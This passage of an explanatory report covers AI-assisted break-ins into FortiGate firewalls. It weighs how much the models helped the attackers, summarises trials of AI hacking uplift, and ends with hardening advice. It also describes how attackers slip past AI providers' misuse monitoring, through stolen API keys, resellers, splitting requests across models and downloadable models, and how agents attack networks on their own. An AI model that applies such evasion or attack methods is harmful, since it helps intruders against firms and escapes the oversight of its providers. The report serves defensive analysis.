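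The operators used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. SpyCloud found login tokens for a Cursor account on the server where they wrote code. It dated the account to 19 May, about eight hours before the earliest FortiGate activity in its data. The scripts had many of the usual signs of AI-written code, such as numbered steps and long explanations. SpyCloud connected the account with several tools, including a program for managing password cracking and several for examining Active Directory.

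They also installed CyberStrike, an AI agent for penetration testing, on a host machine and its seven virtual machines. SOCRadar first inferred that CyberStrike helped to process the captured traffic because its name appeared in the heading of FortigateSniffer's summaries. The name could also have appeared there if CyberStrike had only helped to write FortigateSniffer. The later report has better evidence, including task records in which CyberStrike checked firewalls, Windows systems and storage devices for known flaws, though SOCRadar cautioned that some of the entries were only checklists.

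CyberStrike is a separate project from CyberStrikeAI, the platform that Team Cymru saw on a machine belonging to the attacker Amazon reported. According to its release notes, CyberStrike is in the GitHub account CyberStrikeus, under the AGPL licence. DEV.co lists CyberStrikeAI under Ed1s0nZ's account, with the Apache licence. SOCRadar linked to the CyberStrikeus project, so it was not using "CyberStrike" as a short form of CyberStrikeAI.

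TOXMAN paid for Claude and DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, a service that provides many companies' models through one account. TOXMAN's account had used about $4,554 in credit. This is less than a fifth of SantaAd's first asking price, though SOCRadar called the spending financially significant.

Much of the documented model use was unrelated to logging in to FortiGates. TOXMAN set up 14 agents to look for unknown flaws in the file-sharing program Nextcloud. Eleven of them ran on DeepSeek V3, two on DeepSeek R1 and one on Claude Opus 4. SOCRadar thought it highly likely that TOXMAN had found and exploited such a flaw, but had not finished checking.

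### Comparison with the January to February campaign

| | January to February campaign | FortiBleed |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Weak or reused passwords | Leaked, reused and guessed passwords |
| Further passwords | Configuration files, domain controllers | Configuration files, passing traffic, domain controllers |
| FortiGates | More than 600 | 73,932 to 86,644 with working logins |
| People | One person or a small group | More than 20 names in a shared spreadsheet |
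| AI | Claude, DeepSeek, custom software | Cursor, CyberStrike, Claude, DeepSeek |
| Known outcome | Copied password databases, no known ransomware | Access for sale, at least 12 organisations encrypted |

FortiBleed's operators had working logins for well over a hundred times as many firewalls as Amazon counted. The biggest difference in method was that they recorded live traffic, which Amazon did not report the attacker it studied doing. The recorded traffic could give them passwords that were not in the configuration file, and new passwords after users changed them.

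The difference in organisation matters more for the victims. The attacker Amazon described moved on from difficult networks, while FortiBleed's operators ranked victims by revenue and assigned them to particular people, some of whom specialised in Active Directory or deploying ransomware. SpyCloud found a log recording the theft of 105 GB of files from a Turkish defence contractor, but did not see the files on the servers.

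The gap in technical skill was smaller. SOCRadar judged the operation organised but "not fully mature", with a lot of manual sorting between separate tools, and found no highly advanced programming. SpyCloud saw signs of at least two users of differing ability. According to Paganini, the operators left their password-cracking server on its default login. FortiBleed is a poor test of AI's contribution because its operators had more people and a ransomware business to work with.

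### Whether the two campaigns are connected

None of the FortiBleed researchers discussed here (SOCRadar, SpyCloud, CloudSEK and Beaumont) has connected that campaign with the attacker Amazon reported. The two campaigns have a good deal in common, including working notes or tools in Russian, the use of Claude and DeepSeek, and files that refer to the same 2019 flaw in QNAP storage devices. But many criminals speak Russian, the models are widely available and the flaw is public.

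A more specific clue is the account name "Technical_support", which the attacker in Amazon's report used at the industrial gas company. SOCRadar's table of the most common usernames in the FortiBleed data includes one that starts with "Tech" and has 13 more characters masked, making it the same length as "Technical_support". SOCRadar did not publish the full name, so the match is only probable.

Even an exact match would not identify the attacker. The hidden name appears 1,086 times in SOCRadar's data, so anyone with a list of common FortiGate accounts could have tried it. If the name belonged to one of the hidden accounts Beaumont described, both groups may have been using access left behind by an older ransomware group. But the gas company's account had read-only rights, and an intruder creating an account for later use would normally want full control.

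The dates don't settle the question either. SOCRadar's earliest file is from 28 February, ten days after the last activity Amazon recorded, but it lists login pages for Sophos firewalls and may belong to an earlier campaign by the same operators. The first FortiGate activity in SpyCloud's data is from 19 May, three months after the attacker Amazon tracked was last seen.

The passwords could also have moved from one group to the other. SOCRadar believed that FortiBleed's general password list combined old leaks with purchased data, and some security professionals suspected that the attacker Amazon described was selling access. Investigators could test this by comparing the passwords on the two open servers, but nobody has published a comparison.

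## How much difference the AI made

AI probably saved the attacker weeks of programming and let them work through far more networks than they could have handled by hand. It made little difference at the login pages and did not get them past well-maintained systems. These judgements depend on what the same attacker would have achieved in the same weeks with ordinary scripts and public tools, which nobody can observe.

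To model the risk from AI-assisted attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) starts with a baseline for attackers who use little or no AI, drawn from threat data, past cases and expert review, and then estimates how AI changes it. For a single attacker, the baseline has to be someone with the same skills who uses little or no AI. Amazon judged that the FortiGate attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine work, so comparing them with a complete beginner would exaggerate what AI contributed.

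### Amazon's case for a large difference

Moses argued that a campaign on this scale would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. Schmidt, quoted in CRN, similarly claimed that it would have required "substantial resources and technical expertise".

The best evidence for both claims is the mismatch between the attacker's tools and the attacker's ability. AWS found that the attacker had a large set of custom programs but could not get a failed exploit to work. People who write that much software by hand usually learn to debug it. The attacker apparently had not, which suggests that a model wrote most of the code.

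The mismatch is somewhat smaller than it looks, because repairing an exploit takes specialised knowledge of the target system, while reading settings out of a text file takes only ordinary programming. Many system administrators can do that but wouldn't know how to fix a broken exploit.

The number of tools is weaker evidence of how much difference the AI made. A model can produce a new script in minutes, so its user has little reason to reuse an old one. A human team would probably have used fewer tools, and would have been very unlikely to write the reconnaissance program in two languages. AWS did not estimate how many people or working hours the toolkit would have required without AI.

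### The case that AI only saved effort

Criminals had automated password spraying long before language models existed, and most of the attacker's hacking tools were standard and available for anyone to download. Nick Harris of Assured thought AI had made the process more efficient, but told Williams that the poor quality of the code might have caused the attacker trouble later. Rishi Kaushal of Entrust said the attackers had become faster and cheaper, but no smarter. The incident-response company Arete concluded that AI can improve efficiency at scale but does not replace skill in exploiting systems.

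None of the three dismissed AI's contribution. Arete accepted that the scale would normally have required a larger group, and Harris's main worry was that AI lowers the skill needed for attacks like this. Their disagreement with Amazon is partly about emphasis. If a model wrote in a few weeks what would have taken one person a year, it can be described either as saving effort or as replacing a team.

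The published evidence is not enough to tell whether the attacker could have written the tools without AI, given enough time. The earliest traces of the attacker date from December 2025, when they were already using HexStrike, so there is no earlier work to compare.

### Mass break-ins before language models

Attackers had collected data from far more FortiGates before they had any useful help from language models. In September 2021 a criminal published VPN usernames and passwords from about 87,000 of them, roughly 145 times as many as Amazon counted in the 2026 breach. In January 2025 a group called Belsen Group published configuration files and VPN passwords from about 15,000. That data was from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

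Both collections relied on software flaws. The passwords published in 2021 came from CVE-2018-13379, which let an outsider read a file of VPN users' passwords without logging in. Fortinet had fixed it in 2019, but many owners had not installed the update. The files published in 2025 came from CVE-2022-40684, which let an outsider act as the firewall's administrator. An attacker can use flaws like these on every device that lacks the fix, but guessing works only where someone chose a weak password. The two leaks show that mass theft from FortiGates did not require AI, but they are weaker evidence of how far guessing alone could have gone.

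Mirai is a better comparison for the password guessing. Three young Americans wrote this malware, which spread in 2016 by trying about 60 factory-set logins on cameras, routers and similar devices, and it took over hundreds of thousands of them. A camera with its factory password is an easier target than a company's firewall, but the method was much the same, with a program trying a short list of logins on a very large number of devices.

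The older cases do not include the next step. Whoever downloaded the 2021 or 2025 collection still had to sort the files, connect to the networks and find out what was there. FortiBleed's operators did this on a larger scale than the attacker Amazon described, but they also used AI, so their campaign cannot serve as a baseline for attacks without it.

### The difference at each stage

| Stage | Available without AI | Difference AI probably made |
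|---|---|---|
| Logging in to the firewalls | Scanners and password-guessing scripts | Small |
| Handling the stolen files | A decryption key that other attackers also had | Moderate, mostly time saved |
| Mapping the networks | Open-source scanners and BloodHound | Large across many networks, small in any one |
| Planning the next steps | Public guides, courses and other criminals' advice | Uncertain |
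| Getting past good defences | Public exploits | None that the evidence shows |

The estimate for logging in is fairly reliable. A model may have written the script that tried the passwords, but equivalent scripts were easy to find, and ordinary software can easily handle an average of about 15 firewalls a day.

The difficult part of decrypting the stolen files was already done, because the default key was no longer secret. The remaining work was to write scripts to decrypt and organise hundreds of files. Someone who could already automate routine work might have done this without a model in days or a few weeks.

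Amazon's argument is most convincing for mapping networks. If connecting to one VPN, scanning the network behind it and saving the results took half an hour by hand, the 2,516 targets in the attacker's log would take 1,258 hours, or about 31 40-hour weeks. The attacker's software could work on many networks in parallel without supervision.

But the finished program saved those hours, and a competent programmer could have written a similar one without AI. The model provided the program to someone who might not have been able to write it alone, or not in eight weeks. AI added much less inside any single network, because the port scanner, the vulnerability scanner and BloodHound already automated most of the work.

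The AI's contribution is hardest to judge at the planning stage. A weak attacker can use a model to learn how to get from one login to control of a Windows domain, which would otherwise take study or a more experienced partner. But published accounts identify only three deep intrusions, and AWS did not report whether the AI-written plans worked better than the standard routine, which was short when the attacker already had a domain administrator's password.

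The attacker had AI throughout and still failed against patched services and closed ports, and there is no reason to think they would have done better without it. AI may have let them abandon these targets sooner and move on to others, which would have raised the number of victims without making any one network easier to break into.

### What controlled studies found

The closest experiment is a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The 157 participants attempted simulated attacks that covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

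Access to AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed an attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences in speed were not significant either.

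The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the participants had split evenly by skill level and access to AI, each group would have had about 39 people. With about half of each group succeeding, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups would be:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 39) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points

A true gain of 18 points could easily go undetected in groups of that size.

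Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues called this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it helped them with every task. The FortiGate attacker seems to have followed a similar pattern, starting fast and then stopping repeatedly when something unexpected happened.

The trial's results apply only partly to the campaign because the conditions differed. Participants had eight hours and a chatbot, while the attacker had weeks and at least some use of an AI agent. Participants also had to finish the attack they were given, whereas the attacker could abandon a difficult network and try one of hundreds of others. That made even a small improvement in speed or the odds of success more valuable to the attacker. The trial also did not test building software to process hundreds of victims,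 which is probably where AI helped the attacker most.

A competition run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, showed a different pattern. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without them worked on 36 challenges over three days, and that the best AI-assisted teams produced up to 4.1 times as much as their human-only rivals. Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* adds that some weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower because they could not direct the agent out of loops.

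This would suggest that AI helps experts more than beginners, the opposite of the tendency in RAND's trial. However, the organisers did not assign AI to teams at random, so teams that brought agents may already have been more committed or better prepared. Channel Insider also reports that teams using AI solved 3.2 times as large a share of the challenges as other teams overall, but only 1.7 times as large a share among the top 5% of teams. A training company also has an interest in concluding that beginners still need training. Even so, it is plausible that this attacker was a weak user who got stuck in a loop inside well-maintained networks.

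RAND's result was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, including those that had defeated nearly all the human participants, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

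Two studies of the same challenges, published four weeks apart, point to opposite conclusions about what a novice could do. They are not fully comparable, since the first measured people with AI and the second measured an agent working almost alone. The targets were also deliberately vulnerable and undefended. The models had changed, and so had the way people used them, from asking a chatbot for advice to letting an agent do the work. The FortiGate attacker mostly took advice but also had an agent set up to run some tools.

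### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

By the autumn of 2026, criminals were using agents much more routinely. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an assessment of these attacks, in which it had seen "a marked rise" since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's view that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default and leaked credentials, badly protected programming interfaces and configuration mistakes among these weaknesses. A typical attacker could also already get everything the agents' tools provided.

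The NCSC nevertheless described the platforms as "an uplift in capability", saying that they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run on a large scale. Speed and low cost fit the FortiGate campaign well, but learning from failures does not, because the attacker's notes repeatedly record the same kinds of failure. The NCSC also found the agents noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that future versions might be stealthier.

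Others reached similar conclusions that month. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026) that the weaknesses the agents found were "low sophistication and well understood". Microsoft found that ARTEX added no new attack techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. The NCSC had earlier forecast that, in the period to 2027, AI would improve existing methods of attack without creating new ones, and up to November that forecast had held up well.

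AI may still change who gets attacked, because it reduces the skilled work an attack takes. Florian Roth, head of research at Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and everyone else faced only automated scans. Agents make it practical to examine an ordinary organisation's old systems and forgotten websites closely. The FortiGate campaign was an early and limited example, in which the attacker had plans written for the individual networks of victims who were of no particular importance.

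### What stronger models can do

The finding that AI did not help against good defences applies to one attacker using the models of early 2026. By July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had described an attack called JadePuffer, in which an AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and continued. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, the security company that uncovered the attack, said someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company, was more cautious, pointing out that the agent may have invented a bitcoin address and had not encrypted the victim's data in a way that allowed recovery.

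AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder test. Three OpenAI models tried to take over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

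The test required the models to recover the password hash of a domain's built-in administrator, which is much the same thing that the FortiGate attacker took from weaker networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* gives a time of just over five hours, probably for a single run. The models built their own tools and repaired them when necessary. The FortiGate attacker had also built many tools with AI, but could not compile custom exploits or work out why an exploit had failed.

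AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security team was watching the network. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored logins, was also off. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no logins. The mistake matters less for a comparison with the FortiGate campaign, because its attacker usually reached the internal network through the victim's own VPN with a valid password.

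Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. He also expected openly downloadable models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. Anyone can run such a model on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor its use or close the user's account.

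## What AI companies can do about such users

A company that runs a model for paying customers receives every request they send. AWS described the attacker's AI services as commercial, so at least two companies probably had a chance to notice the campaign while it was going on. Their chances depended on what the attacker asked for.

### What the companies could have seen

Many of the scripts AWS found on the open server did jobs, such as reading configuration files, that an administrator of 200 firewalls could reasonably ask a model to automate. The AI company sees the request for code but not which machines the user later runs it against.

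The request that gave a victim's network layout and working passwords and asked for a plan to break in further is very different, because administrators rarely need a plan for breaking into their own servers. An authorised penetration tester might, but the AI company can't see whether a user has a contract for the work.

| What the attacker wanted | Who else might ask for it |
|---|---|
| A script that reads configuration files | Administrators moving or checking firewalls |
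| A program that scans for login pages | Administrators, security researchers |
| A script that decrypts stored passwords | Penetration testers, a few administrators |
| A plan for breaking into more of a live network, using working passwords | Penetration testers |
| Plans for many unrelated organisations within weeks | Hardly anyone |

An automatic filter's flags are more likely to be correct when criminals make up a larger share of the people sending a given kind of request. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 10,000 people who ask for a scanning program is a criminal, and that a filter catches 90% of criminals but also flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million people, it would flag 90 criminals and 9,999 others, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. If one in ten people who submit a live network's layout with working passwords is a criminal, the same filter would flag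 90 criminals and nine others among 1,000 such people, so about 91% of its flags would be correct.

The pattern across many requests may have been the clearest sign of misuse, since ARXON sent the models data from many victims' networks. A penetration tester may work for several clients in a month, but is unlikely to have permission to attack dozens of unrelated companies around the world. An AI company that judges each request separately would miss this pattern.

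The requests that are easiest to recognise come late. By the time the attacker submitted the network layout, they were already inside the network and had working passwords. Closing the account would have ended the model's help without removing the attacker's access. But the request was detailed enough that the AI company might have been able to identify and warn the victim, which a request for a scanning script would not have allowed.

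### No public statement on this case

Neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek appears to have commented publicly on the campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its section on cyberattacks does not mention the FortiGate campaign, which falls in that period. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for the report, so the omission does not show that it missed this attacker.

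AWS did not say whether the two AI providers were among the partners that received its technical details. It is therefore unknown whether either company closed the attacker's accounts, or whether it did so before Amazon published its findings.

Anthropic could probably have traced the account afterwards by searching its records, if it still had them, for the prompts and Claude answers saved on the open server. The company has used outside information before, when it began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group.

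### The measures and their cost to legitimate testers

AI companies screen requests with misuse classifiers, programs that look for signs of harmful use so that the company can block a request or examine the account. This screening supplements a model's own refusals, which attackers can sometimes bypass. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can limit the harm. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models in most settings where people use them.

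Penetration testers are likely to set off these classifiers often, because they use the same tools as criminals and ask much the same questions. AWS warned security teams that finding the attacker's open-source tools on a network does not prove a break-in, since professionals use them widely. Likewise, a prompt that mentions those tools does not prove criminal intent. A tester whose request is blocked during a job may lose hours or turn to a model with weaker controls.

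Monitoring can also conflict with confidentiality. A testing firm's prompts may describe its clients' weaknesses, so the firm has good reason to want an AI provider that keeps no copies. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic introduced in September to combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This should make screening easier for such firms to accept. However, a provider that kept nothing would struggle to notice a pattern that developed over several weeks.

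Account bans are quick, but they work best against people who can't easily get another account. A mistaken ban could deprive a security tester of a tool they depend on, and the tester may have trouble proving that a client had authorised the work.

Identity checks make it harder to open replacement accounts, and they give investigators a name. They are less useful for telling security testers from criminals, because one person can be both. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as computing undergraduates. One had been an intern at a security company and was applying for an offensive security job at another. In another case, an extortionist claimed to have received $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into. Both the former intern and the extortionist might have passed a check of their professional background.

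Companies can go further by giving their strongest hacking capabilities only to organisations they have vetted. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI began doing this in April 2026, with Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. About 50 partners had access to Mythos, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. Mozilla used Mythos to help fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found.

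Those results also show what testers outside the programme lacked. According to *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, an opinion column in Business Standard, approved users of the later Mythos 5 get a less restricted model but must accept much stricter terms. The column adds that the US Department of Commerce reportedly told Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens from Mythos 5 and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5, then lifted the controls on Fable 5 after negotiations.

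A freelance tester or a small firm will probably find it harder to get approval than Microsoft did, especially outside the United States. Many of the breached firewalls were in South Asia, Latin America and West Africa. Organisations there may rely on local testers whom an American AI company has never heard of.

Companies can also share indicators of compromise and account details, so that a user banned by one company does not simply move to another. But if one company bans a tester by mistake, the others could repeat the error. Sharing also requires trust, which Anthropic and DeepSeek, the two companies whose models this attacker used, may lack. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic named DeepSeek among seven Chinese labs whose attacks it had disrupted. Anthropic calls these attacks illicit distillation,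 in which a lab uses Claude's answers without permission to improve its own models.

### What the misuse reports show about results

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. CBS News reported that only a "small number" of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that independent researchers disputed how new the attack was.

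By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that all the types of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, were working in a similar way. It said it had disrupted the activity in every case, but several of the attackers had already done serious damage:

- A French-speaking political activist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14 of them.
- A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
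- Other suspected affiliates stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider and published some of it to press for a ransom.

These cases show that Anthropic can find attackers and remove them, but not how quickly or how often. The section on cyberattacks omits how long each attacker had used Claude before detection, how many accounts Anthropic closed in total, and how many of those belonged to legitimate testers. Anthropic can't count the attackers it missed, so even complete figures for bans would not give a detection rate.

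Speed matters because some of these break-ins took only hours. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A review that took a day would have come too late for that victim, though it could still have protected the next one. The FortiGate campaign lasted at least 39 days, which left much more time for a ban to make a difference.

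Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and pointed to Mythos's safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well have helped, but the restrictions on who could use Mythos may have helped too. Some misuse may have gone undetected.

### What one company cannot control

The attacker used two models, which limited what either company could see. Claude probably wrote the tools, and DeepSeek probably planned the attacks on particular networks. If so, Anthropic may have received mostly ordinary-looking requests, while the more revealing ones would have gone to DeepSeek or to another company running its models. Anthropic would still have had some chance of noticing, because Claude also assessed victims' weaknesses, according to press accounts, and any hacking tools that the attacker's Claude Code agent ran would normally have sent their output back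 to the model.

Bans and identity checks are also much less effective when an attacker uses someone else's account. Criminals steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI service, and sell them through brokers and unofficial resellers. The political activist in Anthropic's report worked for a month using only stolen keys. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

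Activity on a stolen key appears to the AI company to come from the key's owner, who also pays for it. Cancelling the key stops the attacker until they find another, but it may interrupt the owner's business. Know-your-customer checks don't help, because the customer is real and has passed them. A sudden change in what the account is used for would be a better clue.

Resellers are a problem beyond criminal use. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the labs reached Claude through proxy networks and fake accounts. If unauthorised access is possible on that scale, a single attacker can probably get it too.

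Downloadable models are harder still to police because people can run them privately. DeepSeek released its V4 models for download in April 2026, two months after the campaign ended. The most capable downloadable models need expensive hardware, so many attackers will rent access from a hosting company, which could screen their requests. But attackers can choose from many such companies, and the one with the weakest controls may also be the cheapest.

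Attackers have little financial reason to stay with the American services. By June, according to R&D World, DeepSeek was charging about $0.87 per million tokens (pieces of text) produced by V4-Pro, while OpenAI was charging $30 for GPT-5.5. An attacker who loses a Claude account may get worse results from a cheaper model, but the difference may hardly matter for writing scripts to sort configuration files.

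### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

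Johnson's article treats the release pause and a separate six-week delay as one event. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains that the six-week delay applies to the early training of Anthropic's next model, which the company moved from November to January. The release pause depends on the classifiers, and Amodei gave no date for its end. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to work that included monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others to safety projects.

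The announcement is unusually direct evidence about the quality of the filters, because Anthropic had a commercial reason not to admit that they fell short. It does not show that the filters on existing models had failed, since Amodei was describing the standard for more capable ones. The pause also makes defenders wait longer for better tools. Amodei's wording covers only general release, so Anthropic could still give approved security partners earlier access.

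In the same essay, Amodei argued that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This is largely true of a model that its developer hosts, but much less true of one that anyone can download and modify.

Holding back new models also does not stop attackers who are content with older ones. Scripps News noted that Anthropic had continued to release models in the months before the announcement, including updates to Mythos and Fable. The attackers in Anthropic's September report had used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the FortiGate attacker used models that were available at the start of 2026.

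## Securing a FortiGate and the network behind it

Closing the login page to the internet, requiring a second factor, or choosing a password nobody could guess would probably have been enough to keep the attacker out of the breached firewalls. Closing the page comes first because one change protects every account on the device, including forgotten ones, while the other two measures have to be set up correctly on each account. Using different passwords for the VPN and Windows and isolating the backups limit the damage from a break-in but don't prevent one.

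CISA and the UK's NCSC published advice in June 2026 in response to FortiBleed, which relied on the same weaknesses. CISA listed ending sessions and resetting passwords first because it was writing for organisations whose logins might already have leaked. The recommendations here are ordered for a firewall that nobody has broken into. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Fortinet Customers to Tackle FortiBleed Fallout* reports that the NCSC wanted firewalls to run the latest software, have strong and unique administrator passwords, require multi-factor authentication and stay off the internet. Neither account of the official advice mentions backups, so the backup recommendations here come mainly from AWS.

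### Taking the login page off the internet

When the management interface is closed to the internet, the attacker's scan finds nothing to log in to, so the attacker can't start guessing passwords. Administrators still need access, and they have four main options.

| Option | How administrators connect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No remote administration | On site, from the internal network | Someone has to be there when the firewall needs attention |
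| List of permitted addresses | Over the internet, from approved addresses only | One mistake in the list can reopen the page to everyone |
| Intermediate server | Through a protected server that passes them on to the firewall | The server becomes a target and needs its own second factor |
| Separate management network | Through a network that carries no ordinary traffic | Extra equipment and upkeep |

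Fortinet's *FortiOS 8.0.0 Best Practices* (2026) favours a dedicated management network, ideally one that doesn't connect through the FortiGate, so that administrators can still reach the firewall when a change to the main network goes wrong. A firm with one office and its own IT staff can usually manage without remote administration, but a service provider that looks after dozens of firewalls needs it, and an intermediate server is probably the most practical choice. AWS recommended combining such a server, or a separate network, with a list of permitted addresses.

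A FortiGate has two ways to restrict access by address. "Trusted hosts" are addresses attached to an individual administrator's account. *Securing the FortiGate administrative interface against brute-force attacks* (montyadams, 2026), a Fortinet staff article, warns that an account with no trusted hosts still accepts logins from anywhere. An intruder who adds such an account could therefore undo the protection. A "local-in policy" is safer because it controls which addresses can reach the firewall's own services, whatever accounts exist. However, a badly written policy can also block traffic that the firewall depends on, such as messages between linked devices.

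Blocking IP addresses with a bad reputation is a much weaker measure because an attacker can rent a new one. Fortinet still recommends moving the login page to an unusual port as an extra layer of protection, but this also adds little because FortiBleed's operators targeted the same common alternative ports as this attacker.

Those alternative ports are easy to forget, so an administrator may close the page on the standard port but leave an old port open on a second internet line. The administrator also has to close the remote command line, a separate service usually reached through a protocol called SSH. Trusted hosts have separate entries for IPv6, the newer kind of internet address, so a list that covers only the older kind may be incomplete.

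To check the work, someone should test all ports on every public address of the firewall from outside the company's network. The test may find a VPN login page that needs to be public, but it should not find an administrator login page. If the firewall has a list of permitted addresses, the test has to come from an address that isn't on it.

The security company Bitdefender judged that organisations that already restricted management access largely avoided FortiBleed's initial harvest. That is probably too reassuring, because FortiBleed's operators also guessed passwords on VPN logins, which usually have to stay reachable from the internet.

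### Requiring a second factor everywhere

A second factor protects both the firewall's administrator login and the VPN, which the attacker later logs in to with stolen credentials. The website Datacenter360 called it the single most effective control, which is a reasonable claim for an organisation whose VPN is open to the internet.

CISA asked for phishing-resistant authentication on every administrator and remote-access account. This means a login method that works only on the genuine page, such as a hardware key. A code from a phone app is weaker because a user can be tricked into typing it into a fake page. But Amazon reported no phishing in this campaign, so a code would probably have been enough. A firm that can't yet afford hardware keys for everyone should start with codes.

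Cost is not much of an obstacle for a small firm's administrators. *System administrator best practices for FortiGate and FortiProxy* (Rathan_FTNT, 2020), another Fortinet staff article, says that every registered FortiGate comes with two free tokens for generating codes. It also advises keeping another working administrator account with full rights while setting up the second factor, in case something goes wrong. For VPN users, Fortinet supports personal certificates, digital credentials stored on the user's device, in place of passwords.

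A common mistake is to require a second factor for the VPN but not for the administrator login. An intruder who guesses an administrator password can then copy the configuration file and the passwords in it. If the administrator account is read-only, the VPN's second factor may stop the intruder from using those passwords to log in to the VPN. If the account has full rights, the intruder may be able to create a VPN account that needs no second factor.

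Login codes also can't protect accounts used by software, because a script can't enter a code. Fortinet recommends certificates for scripts that log in to the command line, and other programs use access tokens. Owners should restrict these accounts to the IP addresses where the software runs.

The best way to check that the firewall requires a second factor is to try logging in with only the password, once for each type of account and each way of logging in, because a second factor can be available without being required. From version 7.6.0, FortiOS can refuse logins from administrator accounts stored on the firewall while the organisation's central login server is reachable, which makes it harder to bypass a second factor enforced by that server. One version of this setting still lets these accounts log in through a cable plugged into the device, for emergencies.

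### Replacing default, shared and reused passwords

A strong password stops guessing, but it also has to be unique. SystemTek's *NCSC issues advice following global targeting of Fortinet firewalls and VPN gateways* (2026) includes the NCSC's explanation of credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from one service on others. Even a long password gives no protection against this if its owner has used it elsewhere and it has leaked. FortiOS has enforced a password policy by default since version 7.6.5, but its rules on password composition can't detect whether someone also uses the password on another website.

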